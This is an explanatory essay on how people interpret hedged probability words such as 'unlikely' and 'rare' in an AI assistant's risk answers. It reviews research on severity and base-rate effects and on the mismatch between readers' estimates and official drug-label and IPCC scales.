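# Do users misread an AI assistant's hedges when the stakes are high?

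## What does a word like "unlikely" mean to the person who reads it?

A hedge is wording that marks a statement as less than certain, such as "possibly", "unlikely" or "I'm not sure". When an AI assistant hedges an answer about risk, the reader has to work out how large a risk the hedge describes. Suppose a user who has just started taking blood-pressure tablets asks an assistant whether the tablets could make their face swell, and the assistant replies that this is unlikely.

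Three numbers lie behind that reply. There is the true risk, meaning the share of patients like this user who will in fact have the reaction; call it 0.2%. There is the intended probability, which is the number that the speaker has in mind, or that an official scale assigns to the word; call it 1%. And there is the reading, the number that the user would give if someone asked what chance the word conveys. A reading of 15% would not be strange. With these made-up figures the user's whole error, in percentage points, splits into two parts:

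reading − true risk = (reading − intended probability) + (intended probability − true risk)

15 − 0.2 = (15 − 1) + (1 − 0.2)

The assistant's imperfect knowledge of the drug accounts for 0.8 points of the error, and the user's misreading of the word accounts for the other 14. The two errors can also partly cancel: if the true risk were 10%, the user would still have misread the assistant by 14 points but would end up only 5 points from the truth.

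An experimenter can ask human speakers what probability they intended. It is less obvious that a language model has such a probability in the first place. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), most researchers who study how models express uncertainty prompt the model to state its confidence, usually as a number.

### Event hedges and answer hedges

"Unlikely" is a probability word (researchers say "verbal probability expression"), a hedge that states how likely an event is. In the tablet example it is an event hedge, because it gives the chance that something happens to the patient. If the assistant had added "but I may be wrong about this drug", that would have been an answer hedge, which gives the speaker's confidence in its own statement. An answer hedge can also apply to a fact that anyone can look up, as in "I think the maximum dose is 40 mg".

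Human speakers divide their vocabulary in a similar way. In *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, Teigen (2022) reviews research in which people mostly used "chance", "likely" and "probability" for frequencies and random variation, and "sure", "confident" and "certain" for what a person knows. The numbers people give also differ, even for the same event. In an experiment Teigen describes, people would say "I am 70% certain" that a competitor would win a race, but "it is 60% certain".

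The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has rules meant to keep likelihood and confidence separate. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) provides one set of terms for likelihood and another for confidence in a finding. The confidence terms run from "very low" to "very high" and should not be translated into probabilities. Authors may not write "about as likely as not" to mean that they do not know. Even so, Janzwood, in *Confident, likely, or both?*, reports criticism that the distinctions between the scales remain unclear. An assistant's "it's probably safe" follows no such rule, so a user can read it as a statement of either likelihood or confidence.

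Most research on severity concerns event hedges, and most of it concerns human speakers. Research on AI has focused more on answer hedges. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), for instance, found that 75.3% of language models' wrong answers had no hedge. That result doesn't show how a patient interprets "unlikely".

### Two ways to measure a reading

Researchers usually show people a sentence and ask them for a number from 0 to 100. Suppose ten people read "An allergic reaction to this drug is unlikely" and answer 5, 10, 10, 15, 20, 20, 20, 25, 30 and 45. The average is 20%, and the highest answer is nine times the lowest. Researchers use the same method for hedges in answers to questions. For a benchmark in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), five people gave ratings of 50, 55, 60, 45 and 65 to a sentence that began "If I recall correctly, it might have been" and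 ended in a date.

The method is quick but coarse, because people tend to round their estimates. *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* reports the results of Kucharski's online quiz, which had more than 5,000 participants. Over half of their percentage estimates were multiples of 10, and almost a third ended in 5. This is a serious limitation for drug risks, because many side effects have a risk between 0 and 1%, and someone who answers in whole numbers can't give an estimate in that range.

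A membership function takes longer to collect and holds more. The researcher asks how well 10% fits the word, then how well 20% fits it, and so on up the scale, and the reader answers each time with a value from 0 (not at all) to 1 (absolutely). Two invented readers of "unlikely" might respond as follows:

| Probability | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
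| Reader A | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Reader B | 0 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The values in a row need not add up to 1, because they measure how well "unlikely" fits each probability, not how likely each probability is. Both readers' values peak at 20%, so both would probably answer 20 if asked for a single number. But Reader A would half accept "unlikely" as a description of a 40% risk, while Reader B would consider it wrong.

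Ho, Budescu and colleagues, in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (2015), credit the technique to Wallsten, Budescu and their co-workers. Ho's team had 34 Canadian intelligence analysts judge eleven probabilities, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, for each of eight phrases. Each analyst therefore made 88 judgements, and this burden is one of the drawbacks Teigen mentions. In a separate study of climate language, the team asked participants only for a lower bound, an upper bound and a best estimate for each phrase, then reconstructed the curve from those three values.

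How people are asked what a probability expression means seems to make little difference to group results. In *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions* (1989), Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz asked people for the single number that best fit an expression, the range of numbers that fit it, and the expressions that fit each multiple of 5%. The three methods gave highly consistent answers.

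### How far readers differ

In *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (1990), Mosteller and Youtz compiled the average probabilities that people assigned to 52 expressions in 20 studies. Most participants were students, physicians, other medical workers or science writers. For most expressions, the averages differed only modestly between studies, even though occupations, question formats and contexts varied. Mosteller and Youtz thought these averages might serve as the basis for a standard code for the expressions.

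They also found that adding "very" roughly halves the distance between a word and the nearer end of the scale. A group that reads "likely" as 70% should therefore read "very likely" as about 85%, and a group that reads "unlikely" as 20% should read "very unlikely" as about 10%. Words that sound absolute averaged slightly short of 0% or 100%: "always" averaged 98%, "certain" 95% and "never" 1%.

These averages, however, can be stable even when individuals disagree a great deal. Teigen's review finds that groups generally agree, but that individuals differ more than most people seem to realize. In one study Teigen cites, people's estimates for "not certain" ranged from 5% to 70%. For "likely", *The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities* (Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2022) cites estimates from 50% to 95%.

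Of the common words, "possible" is the one people understand least consistently. Mosteller and Youtz found stable averages for the other words but made an exception for "possible" because it had distinctly different meanings for different people. Ulmer and colleagues report that people use and interpret it over a range of 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. A plausible explanation is that some people take "possible" to mean only that something isn't impossible, while others take it to mean a moderate chance. An assistant that calls a drug reaction "possible" therefore tells its user very little about how often the reaction happens.

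*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes reviews in which people differed from one another but each person was consistent. Someone who takes "likely" to mean at least 50% tends to do so again, while another person may just as regularly take it to mean at least 75%. Other studies contradict this, finding that context can change how the same person reads a word. Because people differ so much, a small effect of context will be hard to detect in an experiment unless the same participants read the same word in both contexts or the groups are large.

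Vogel's team pooled studies again, this time covering 21 articles and 35 expressions. Their averages rise fairly evenly from 7% for "impossible" to 95% for "definite", but the studies differed significantly from one another on 29 of the 35 expressions, a less reassuring result than the one from 1990. About half of the studies gave the words no particular context, and only one questioned patients, so the averages are weak evidence for how a worried person reads a sentence about facial swelling.

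Even so, AI developers already use such tables. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) uses the averages from Vogel and colleagues to choose which hedge a model should attach to an answer at a given level of confidence. The model's hedges are therefore based on how people, mostly students or medical staff, interpreted probability words.

### Two official scales

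An institution can define the probability a word is meant to convey. The IPCC did this for climate findings, and the European Commission did it for side effects in its 2009 guideline on the summary of product characteristics, the reference document on a medicine for health professionals. HALMED, the Croatian medicines regulator, traces the side-effect categories to an international working group, CIOMS III, in *Adverse Drug Reactions in Summaries of Product Characteristics and Patient Information Leaflets*.

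| Scale | Word | Intended probability |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC likelihood | Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| | Very likely | 90–100% |
| | Likely | 66–100% |
| | About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| | Unlikely | 0–33% |
| | Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| | Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |
| European drug labelling | Very common | 10% or more |
| | Common | 1% to under 10% |
| | Uncommon | 0.1% to under 1% |
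| | Rare | 0.01% to under 0.1% |
| | Very rare | under 0.01% |

The climate panel's ranges overlap, so an outcome with a 0.5% chance is exceptionally unlikely, very unlikely and unlikely at the same time. Mastrandrea and colleagues also allow the ranges to have "fuzzy" boundaries. The drug categories do not overlap, and each of the middle ones spans a factor of ten. For patient leaflets, the European Medicines Agency recommends simpler wording that drops the lower limit, so a rare side effect "may affect up to 1 in 1,000 people".

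A side effect that affects 5% of patients is "common" on a European drug label, while an outcome with the same chance is "very unlikely" on the climate panel's scale. The drug scale doesn't define "unlikely", the word the assistant used in the opening example. If the user applied the climate panel's definition instead, the answer could mean any risk from zero to one in three.

Readers do not naturally interpret these words as either scale defines them. Ho and colleagues used American participants' judgements of four phrases, shown without any surrounding sentence, to work out the range of numbers each phrase fitted better than the other three did. "Unlikely" came out at 15–40% by membership functions and 15–45% by single best estimates, and "very unlikely" at 0–15% by both. The mismatch is much larger for drug labels. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities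 in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed health studies in which average readings of "rare" ran from 7% to 21%, against an official ceiling of 0.1%.

### Severity, base rate and stakes

Mastrandrea and colleagues treat risk as a function of probability and consequence. Severity is part of the consequence, meaning how bad the outcome would be if it happened. In principle, a probability word describes only how likely the outcome is. The European guideline keeps probability and severity separate by sorting side effects by frequency, then by seriousness within each frequency group. But severity can change how people read a probability word, and the climate panel's authors have been warned of this since 2010.

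The base rate is how often an event happens in general, which can differ from the true risk in a particular case. Facial swelling may affect 0.2% of all patients on a drug but a far larger share of those who have had it before. Severity and base rate are easy to confuse because they tend to vary together. The European guideline has a model statement for an imaginary medicine that causes dizziness and headache in about 6% of patients and serious acute liver injury in fewer than 1 in 1,000. If people read a word differently for the headache and for the liver injury, either severity or base rate could be the reason. To isolate severity, an experimenter has to compare a mild and a grave outcome that are equally frequent.

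Stakes are what the reader stands to lose or gain by acting on the answer. A pharmacology student and a patient about to take the first tablet of a drug may read the same sentence about a liver injury it can cause. The injury's severity and base rate are the same for both readers, but only the patient has to decide whether to take it. Experimenters can vary severity by rewording a scenario, but real stakes are much harder to arrange. Of the 33 health studies that Andreadis and colleagues reviewed, 14 included patients, and most of those patients answered questions about hypothetical situations.

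## Do people read the same word as a higher chance when the outcome is worse?

When two outcomes are equally common, people tend to read the same word as a higher chance for the worse one. This severity effect is small, probably between three and eight percentage points, and one large experiment with phrases such as "a few people" did not find it. When experimenters let frequency vary, the pattern often reverses, because grave outcomes tend to be rare and people tend to read a word as a lower chance when the event is rare. The participants in all these experiments were interpreting a human speaker or a written scenario, so applying the results to an AI assistant is an inference.

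Some invented numbers show how rarity can hide the effect. Suppose people read "unlikely" as 20% when it describes a mild rash that many patients get. With liver failure, the severity raises their reading by 5 points and the rarity lowers it by 8:

difference in reading = severity effect + base-rate effect

17 − 20 = 5 + (−8)

An experimenter who asks only about the rash and the liver failure sees a drop of 3 points and may conclude that people discount bad news. To find the 5-point effect, the experimenter has to remove the base-rate term or estimate it separately.

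### Warts, ulcers and skin cancer

By 1990 researchers knew that context changes how people read a probability word, and they had attributed this to base rates. Weber and Hilton, in *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words* (1990), concluded that the perceived severity of the outcome also matters. According to Patt and Schrag's *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability* (2003), Weber and Hilton asked people what number their doctor had in mind when describing the chance of conditions such as warts, stomach ulcers and skin cancer. The doctor used the same phrases each time, such as "slight chance".

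At first, people gave lower numbers for the more serious conditions. Weber and Hilton attributed this to base rates, since people generally assume that worse conditions are rarer. Later in the experiment, they told participants that the conditions were equally common. The numbers then rose with severity, but fell once the conditions became life-threatening, so that a "slight chance" of cancer got a lower number than a "slight chance" of something moderately serious.

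The instruction about base rates is a weak control. Telling people that skin cancer is as common as warts does not make them believe it, and if they still thought cancer was rarer, that alone could explain the fall at the top of the scale. Weber and Hilton also had to separate the effects of frequency and seriousness statistically. Such an analysis compares conditions that people consider about equally common and checks whether the more serious ones get higher readings. This works badly when more serious conditions also tend to be rarer, because the result then depends heavily on the few conditions that are both grave and common, or both trivial and rare.

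Andreadis and colleagues, who list the sample as 85 undergraduates, had moderate concerns about the study's risk of bias. Weber and Hilton also found strong effects of context that neither severity nor base rate explained. Medical conditions can evidently differ in other ways that matter to readers, which is another reason to be wary of experiments that compare one condition with another.

### Headaches and blindness

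An experimenter can also give readers the base rate as a number. Fischer and Jungermann (1996) did this in *Rarely Occurring Headaches and Rarely Occurring Blindness*, a study of how people interpret frequency words such as "rarely" in medical contexts. If readers know that headaches and blindness affect the same share of patients, they don't have to guess from experience which is rarer.

Later researchers disagree about what the study found. Harris and Corner (2011), in *Communicating Environmental Risks*, cite it as finding no severity effect. Bonnefon and Villejoubert, in *Tactful or Doubtful?* (2006), list it among studies that demonstrate one, without giving figures. These descriptions could both be accurate if severity mattered in only part of the study, but that is a guess. Because the citations conflict, the study can't safely be used as evidence for or against a severity effect.

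This method could hide an effect of severity. A reader who has just seen a figure for how often a side effect occurs may repeat that figure, or one near it, when asked what "rarely" means. The answers for headache and blindness would then be similar even if severity normally changes how people read the word. A null result with numerical base rates would therefore show that people can use a number when they have one, but it would be much weaker evidence about readers who have only the word.

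### A hurricane, snow flurries and drug side effects

Patt and Schrag found the opposite of a severity effect. They were studying the climate panel's official scale, which then defined "unlikely" as a 10–33% chance and "very unlikely" as 1–10%. In early September 2001, they surveyed 152 science undergraduates at Boston University, using four versions of a short questionnaire.

Half of the students played television viewers. Some read that a powerful hurricane near Bermuda might hit land near Boston, with winds of over 100 miles per hour and extensive flooding. Others read that a cold front might bring snow flurries. In both versions the forecaster called the event "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely", and the viewers chose one of the panel's seven probability ranges. Their most common answer was 1–10% for the hurricane and 10–33% for the snow.

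The other half played forecasters, who were told that the chance was 10% and had to pick a word for it. "Unlikely" was the most popular choice for both events, but more students chose a stronger term, such as "medium likelihood" or "likely", for the hurricane. Patt and Schrag's explanation is that forecasters exaggerate the chance of a disaster and viewers, expecting this, discount the forecast, so they end up with roughly the right estimate. If a fixed scale stops writers from exaggerating, readers still discount what they read and so underestimate the worst risks.

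To show what this could cost, Patt and Schrag imagine a hurricane that has a 10% chance of causing $10 million of damage, an expected loss of $1 million. Viewers who think the chance is 5% expect a loss of only $500,000 and will buy too little insurance. The 5% figure is hypothetical, and no student in the study gave that estimate.

A hurricane differs from snow flurries in more than the harm it does, which makes the experiment hard to interpret. Bostonians see snow every winter but very seldom see a devastating hurricane, and the questionnaire reminded the students that such storms usually hit the Carolinas or head out to sea. Someone who thinks Boston hurricanes are rare has a reason to read "unlikely" as a lower chance, whether or not the storm would damage anything. Snow in early September is unusual too, as the questionnaire also mentioned, but Patt and Schrag did not report asking the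 students how common they thought either event was. We therefore can't tell how much of the gap came from rarity and how much, if any, came from severity. A fair test would need a harmless storm that people consider just as rare as the destructive one.

The wording may also have widened the gap. "Unlikely, perhaps very unlikely" contains two terms, and the two most popular answers were exactly the ranges that the official scale assigned to them. A student who leaned only slightly towards "very unlikely" moved a whole category down. Because the students chose ranges, the experiment doesn't measure the gap in percentage points. The viewers were also split between the events, with about 38 for each.

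Research on drug side effects shows the same reversal. Andreadis and colleagues pooled the average readings of "rare" and "common" separately for mild and severe events, with three studies behind each figure:

| Word | Mild event | Severe event | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 14.1% | 10.1% | −4.1 points |
| Common | 50.5% | 43.1% | −7.4 points |

People took both "rare" and "common" to mean a lower probability when the event was severe. The difference for "rare" could easily be due to chance, since the 95% confidence intervals mostly overlap (5% to 15% for severe events and 8% to 20% for mild ones), but the intervals for "common" barely touch.

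These figures would be evidence against a severity effect if the mild and severe events had been equally frequent, but Andreadis and colleagues do not report that the original researchers matched them for frequency. The lower readings for severe events may mean that rarity lowered people's estimates by more than severity raised them, or that severity had no effect. The pooled figures do describe, fairly directly, how people read ordinary drug information.

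Severity and base rate can also be hard to separate in criminal investigation. An offender profile describes the likely characteristics of an unknown criminal, and *Interpreting claims in offender profiles* (Villejoubert, Almond and Alison, 2009) considered both base rates and perceived dangerousness as influences on how people interpret the probability phrases in these profiles. A history of serious violence makes an offender more dangerous than a history of shoplifting does, but it is also less common, so a profile that calls each "likely" poses the same problem as the hurricane and snow examples.

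### The same event with different consequences

Harris and Corner avoided the problem by keeping the event fixed and changing only its consequences. In their first study, the island under threat was flat in one version and had protective cliffs in the other. Cliffs greatly affect the islanders' safety but not how often the event occurs. The base rate a reader has in mind should therefore be the same for both islands, so rarity can't explain a difference in the readings.

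This is a stronger control than a statistical adjustment, because the researcher does not have to know what base rate readers assume, or measure it without error. Readers do not have to accept an implausible statement about how common cancer is. The base-rate term in the earlier sum is zero by design. The method also removes some of the unexplained differences that Weber and Hilton found, since two versions of one island have far more in common than warts and cancer do.

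Harris and Corner repeated the comparison with particles that were either poisonous or harmless, and again with transports that carried either uranium or drinking water. People gave higher readings in the graver version all three times:

| Graver version | Milder version | Participants | Partial eta squared | Approximate gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat island | Island with cliffs | 101 | .081 | 0.6 |
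| Poisonous particles | Harmless particles | 83 | .087 | 0.6 |
| Uranium | Drinking water | 191 | .04 | 0.4 |

Partial eta squared is the share of the variation in people's answers that goes with severity, once the analysis has set aside the variation that goes with the other factors in the experiment. A value of .081 means about 8%. The last column translates this into the distance between the two average readings, with the spread of individual answers as the unit. If each participant saw only one version and the two groups were the same size, the conversion is

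gap = 2 × √(η² / (1 − η²))

so that .081 gives 2 × √(.081 / .919), or 0.59.

By the usual conventions these are small to medium effects, but the samples leave a lot of room for error. On the same assumptions, the 95% interval is about 0.2 to 1.0 standard deviations for the island study and about 0.1 to 0.7 for the transports. The three studies agree on the direction of the shift, but its size is much less certain.

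The event is clearly the same in both versions of the island scenario. The transports leave a little more doubt, because readers may assume that people take more care with uranium than with water. But extra care would make a uranium accident rarer, which should lower the reading for the more serious version. This would hide a severity effect rather than create one, and it might partly explain why the uranium study found the smallest effect of the three. Harris and Corner's experiments are the best evidence that severity by itself makes people read a probability word as a higher chance.

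But these findings are about environmental hazards, and with medical outcomes it is hard to vary severity without also varying frequency. A researcher can put cliffs around an imagined island without changing its weather, but mild and fatal liver failure differ in frequency as well as severity. Bonnefon and Villejoubert avoided this problem by choosing two conditions with similar incidence in the French population, deafness and insomnia, and they also found a severity effect.

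### A large experiment that found no effect

Clelland (2022), in *Understanding how Pragmatic Factors influence Ambiguity in the Production and Comprehension of Health Information*, used the same pair of conditions in a much larger test than any of Harris and Corner's. Clelland preregistered the experiment, fixing the method and analysis before collecting the data. The 673 participants imagined that they had early muscular dystrophy, a progressive muscle disease, and that their doctor was offering a new drug. When asked about side effects, the doctor said that "a few", "some", "many" or "most" people get insomnia or deafness after taking it. Each participant saw one of the eight combinations and then estimated, from 0 to 100%, their own chance of getting the side effect.

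Clelland expected higher estimates for deafness than for insomnia, especially when the doctor said "a few". The difference between the two fell just short of statistical significance (p = .051), and the effect of severity did not reliably depend on which of the four words the doctor used. The choice of word had a much larger effect than severity, with a partial eta squared of about .46 against .006, calculated from Clelland's test statistics.

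The data limit how large an effect severity could have, though a p-value of .051 doesn't prove that it has none. The observed gap is about 0.15 standard deviations, and with 673 participants, a gap much beyond 0.3 in either direction would be hard to reconcile with the results. Even the smallest of Harris and Corner's three estimates is above 0.3, so an effect as large as theirs would almost certainly have shown up.

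There are at least three reasons why it might not have, even if the severity effect is real:

- "A few people" describes how many people in a group are affected, whereas "unlikely" describes the chance of an event. Readers may treat a rough headcount as a fact about other patients and leave it alone.
- Insomnia and deafness may be about equally common as illnesses, but people probably think of insomnia as a much more common side effect of a drug. That would lower the estimates for deafness and cancel some of the effect.
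- Each participant saw only one side effect. Clelland raises the possibility that the severity manipulation was too weak, and someone who never compares deafness with insomnia may not register how much worse it is.

Clelland also asked participants a different question, "What is your likelihood of getting this side effect?", which they could answer with what they believed about themselves. Weber and Hilton asked, "What number did the doctor have in mind?", so participants had to interpret the doctor. A patient could think that the doctor meant 5% and still fear that their own risk was 20%, but only the 5% is strictly a reading of what the doctor said.

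In experiments with ratios such as "1 in 10", Clelland found that severity did lead people to overestimate health risks. A ratio already states the chance, so severity must have affected something other than the interpretation of a vague word, such as how large a 10% risk felt. Some apparent severity effects on words may likewise come from the reader's own sense of danger. An experiment that measures only the reader's estimate of their personal risk cannot separate this from a change in how they interpret the word.

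### The size of the shift

Few of the experiments that control for base rate measure the effect directly in percentage points. In one that does, by Bonnefon and Villejoubert, the probability that best fitted a doctor's "possibly" averaged 67% for deafness and 59% for insomnia, a difference of 8 points.

To convert the gaps in Harris and Corner's studies from standard deviations to percentage points, we have to multiply them by a typical standard deviation of answers. Clelland asked 474 people what percentage of patients they associated with "a few", "some", "many" and "most", and the standard deviations ranged from 9 to 14 points. If answers for probability words vary about as much, gaps of 0.4 to 0.6 standard deviations are roughly 4 to 8 points.

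The true figure could well be lower. Small studies that find an effect tend to overestimate its size, and Harris and Corner's results are statistically compatible with a gap of only 0.2 or 0.3 standard deviations. Bonnefon and Villejoubert found a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation among 810 participants. If the standard deviation is 13 points, as it was for "some" and "many", a gap of that size is about 3 points.

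Readers differ from one another by far more than the severity of the outcome shifts their answers. The standard deviations in Bonnefon and Villejoubert's study were 32 and 33 points, so two people chosen at random would typically differ by 30 points or more over the same sentence. If one person's answer for deafness were compared with another's for insomnia, the deafness answer would be higher about 57 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. In the health studies that Andreadis and colleagues reviewed, individual answers ranged from 0 to 80% for "rare" and from 0 to 85% for "unlikely".

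Severity also explains little of the mismatch between readers' estimates and official scales. In two large studies of the European drug-label terms, with 1,053 participants in total, an average of about 70% of people gave a number outside the official range. That proportion was similar whether the side effects were mild, severe or of unspecified severity. A patient who takes "rare" to mean 10% has an estimate a hundred times the official maximum of 0.1%. Even if severity had added 4 percentage points to that estimate, the remaining 6% would still be sixty times the maximum.

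In the example of the blood-pressure tablets, the user read "unlikely" as 15% when the assistant meant 1%. If these results carry over to an AI assistant, the severity of a swollen face might account for 3 to 8 of those 14 percentage points, and the rest of the gap would remain if the side effect were a mild rash. The effect can be seen only in the average over many readers, because 15% is an ordinary reading of "unlikely" for any outcome.

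## Does an event's rarity raise or lower the reading?

Rarity lowers the reading. People take the same word to mean a smaller chance when they think the event is rare than when they think it is common, which researchers call the base-rate effect. People also read "rare" on a drug leaflet as a chance of about 10%, although the official maximum is 0.1%. Both findings can be true because the base-rate effect is a difference between two readings of the same word, not between a reading and the official figure. Someone who reads "rare" as 14% for a familiar side effect and 10% for an unusual one shows the base-rate effect, but both answers are at least 100 times the official maximum.

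As with severity, the evidence comes from forecasts, leaflets and survey questions, not from answers by an AI assistant.

### Sprained ankles and flu shots

The US National Weather Service has long had a fixed vocabulary for the probability of rain. According to *A review of human linguistic probability processing* (Wallsten and Budescu, 1995), forecasters could write "slight chance" only for 10% or 20%, "chance" only for 30% to 50%, and "likely" only for 60% or 70%. Weather forecasters should therefore be the people most likely to attach a stable number to the word "chance".

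Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox (1986), in *Base rate effects on the interpretations of probability and frequency expressions*, gave professional forecasters statements about medicine instead of rain. On average, the forecasters read "chance" as 39% when it referred to an ankle twisted in a soccer game being sprained rather than broken, a very common outcome, and as 18% when it referred to a life-threatening reaction to a flu shot. The second figure is well outside the Weather Service's prescribed range, and Wallsten and Budescu concluded that nobody can dictate what such words mean.

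The two events also differ in severity, but that makes the result more convincing, because a severity effect would have raised the reading for the flu shot and narrowed the 21-point gap. If severity added 3 to 8 points, as it seems to in experiments that hold frequency constant, rarity must have lowered the reading by 24 to 29 points.

In a second experiment, students judged pairs of forecasts that differed only in how likely the event was before any forecast, as rated by a separate group of people. For example, when the forecast was about snow in the mountains of North Carolina, the students read "probable" as a higher chance for December than for October. Snow does much the same harm in either month, so severity can't explain the difference.

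Readings of "possible" and of stronger words such as "usually" rose steeply with the base rate, while readings of low-probability words such as "rarely" changed much less.

### An average of the word and the event

Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox thought that the students' readings looked like some kind of average of the word's meaning and the event's base rate. The simplest version is

reading = w × word + (1 − w) × base rate

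where "word" is the number that the reader would give without any context, and w is the weight, between 0 and 1, that the reader gives to it. All the numbers in this table are invented to illustrate the formula:

| Word | Number on its own | Weight (w) | Reading if base rate is 70% | Reading if base rate is 5% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | 45% | 0.6 | 55% | 29% | 26 points |
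| Rarely | 10% | 0.6 | 34% | 8% | 26 points |
| Rarely | 10% | 0.9 | 16% | 9.5% | 6.5 points |

For "possible" and the common event, the sum is 0.6 × 45 + 0.4 × 70, or 55. With the same weight, "rarely" moves exactly as much as "possible", because the difference is always (1 − w) × (70 − 5), whatever the word means. In the experiments, though, low words moved much less. For the average to match these results, readers must give more weight to a low word than to a neutral one, as in the last row.

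This is plausibly because "possible" conveys so little about frequency that readers have to rely on what they know about the event. They need less outside knowledge to interpret "rarely", which already means that the event is uncommon.

"Unlikely" is also a low word, so the same should hold for it. Suppose a patient would read "unlikely" as 20% without context, gives the word a weight of 0.9, and knows that facial swelling affects 0.2% of people who take a certain blood-pressure tablet. The formula gives a reading of 18%, which is only 2 points lower than the reading without context and still ninety times the base rate. In six health studies that Andreadis and colleagues pooled, the average reading of "unlikely" was 17.7%.

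The formula uses the base rate the reader has in mind, which may be far from the true one. Most patients have no idea how often a given tablet causes swelling. Some will guess too high, and others will have only the hedge itself to judge by.

The weak effect for low words isn't settled, though. Wallsten and Budescu describe experiments by Tsao and Wallsten in which an event was one of either two or four possible outcomes. If the outcomes are equally likely, going from two to four lowers the base rate from a half to a quarter. The number of outcomes affected how people interpreted probability phrases, particularly low and medium ones. Low words can evidently shift with context, so an estimate for "unlikely" that ignores the event would be too simple.

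### What "rare" means on a drug leaflet

Researchers test how readers interpret the words European drug leaflets use for the likelihood of side effects by giving one group a leaflet with the word and another group the same leaflet with a number, then asking both how probable the side effect is. Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues pooled ten randomised trials of this kind, with 2,145 observations, in *Words or numbers?* (2014). The last column of the table shows how much higher the estimates were in the groups that saw words. The average readings in the table come from the broader set of health studies that Andreadis and colleagues reviewed.

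| Word | Official maximum | Average reading | Reading ÷ maximum | Word group minus number group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 10% | 58.7% | 6 | 35.4 points |
| Uncommon | 1% | 17.6% | 18 | 11.2 points |
| Rare | 0.1% | 10.0% | 100 | 10.1 points |

The official maximum falls by a factor of 100 from "common" to "rare", but the average reading falls only by a factor of about 6. The estimate for "rare" is fairly precise, with a 95% confidence interval of 8% to 12%. The estimate of the gap between the word and number groups is less precise, with an interval of 4.6 to 15.6 points.

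Readers were further from the truth than those gaps show, because people who saw a number also overestimated. Where Büchter and colleagues could check, only 9% to 50% of people in the number groups gave the probability they had just read. Some may have thought they were more prone to side effects than other people, and others may have had trouble with the numbers.

Nine of the ten trials asked people to imagine taking a drug. The exception was a trial by Knapp, Raynor and Berry (2004), in *Comparison of two methods of presenting risk information to patients*, who recruited 120 people at cardiac rehabilitation clinics in Leeds. All of them were taking a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, and each read about one real side effect of it. There were four groups of 30:

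| Side effect | True risk | Average estimate from the word | Average estimate from the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constipation ("common") | 2.5% | 34.2% | 8.1% |
| Pancreatitis ("rare") | 0.04% | 18.0% | 2.1% |

The patients who read "common" overestimated the risk of constipation by a factor of about 14, and those who read "rare" overestimated the risk of pancreatitis by a factor of 450. Knapp and colleagues report that the average estimate for "rare" was 18 times the official upper limit, but it was actually 180 times the limit, because the estimate was 18% and the limit is 0.1%.

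As in Clelland's experiment, the patients estimated their own risk, not what the word meant. Half of them had taken a statin for at least six months, and any who had done so without getting pancreatitis had some reason to give a low estimate. That makes the average of 18% even more striking. With about 30 people in each group, a few very high answers could have raised the average considerably, but the result agrees with the larger body of trials.

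Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information*, searched for studies up to July 2026 and again found that words such as "common" and "rare" lead people to make higher estimates than numbers do. They found little evidence on whether the wording of leaflets changes how people take their medicines or how often they come to harm.

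### Why the gap is widest for tiny risks

In a vaccine survey, people gave similar estimates for side effects described with the same word, so they overestimated the rarest one. *Association between Risk Communication Format and Perceived Risk of Adverse Events* (Rosen, Chang and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 939 US adults about COVID-19 vaccination. Participants who were given the risks in words read that fatigue, headache and fever were all "common", and on average they put their own risk at 50%, 45% and 41%. The published rates were 47%, 41% and 8%. Their estimates were roughly right for fatigue and headache but 33 percentage points too high for fever.

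"Common" seems to have an ordinary meaning of somewhere between 40% and 60%, and people are wrong to the extent that the true rate is somewhere else. The same reasoning applies to "rare", with an ordinary meaning of about 10%:

| True risk | Reading of "rare" | Error in points | Reading ÷ true risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 9 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 9.9 | 100 |
| 0.01% | 10% | 9.99 | 1,000 |

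As the risk shrinks, the error can never exceed 10 percentage points, but the proportional error grows without limit. This is why, in the same research, the error for "rare" can be smaller than the error for "common" in percentage points but much larger in proportion.

The proportion matters when someone weighs a risk against a benefit. A drug might prevent a heart attack in 2% of patients and cause an equally serious reaction in 0.1%. The benefit outweighs the harm by 20 to 1. A patient who reads "rare" as 10% will think the harm outweighs the benefit by 5 to 1, and may well refuse the drug.

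A different word wouldn't solve the problem, because ordinary English has very few words for such small chances. In a study of general-practice patients that Büchter and colleagues cite, the two terms with the lowest readings were "rarely", at 7.5%, and "almost never", at 9.9%. Adding "very" doesn't help much either. If each "very" halves the reading, as Mosteller and Youtz found, it would take ten to bring "rare" from 10% down to about 0.01%.

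Webster, Weinman and Rubin (2017), in *People's Understanding of Verbal Risk Descriptors in Patient Information Leaflets*, tested 19 phrases on 1,003 adults in England. The phrases included the official terms and others built on "likely" and "chance", from "very high chance" to "extremely unlikely". The answers formed only two patterns, one for the high phrases and one for the low ones, and the distributions within each group were nearly identical whichever adjective or adverb the phrase contained. Webster's team concluded that people mentally reduce every phrase to "likely" or "not likely".

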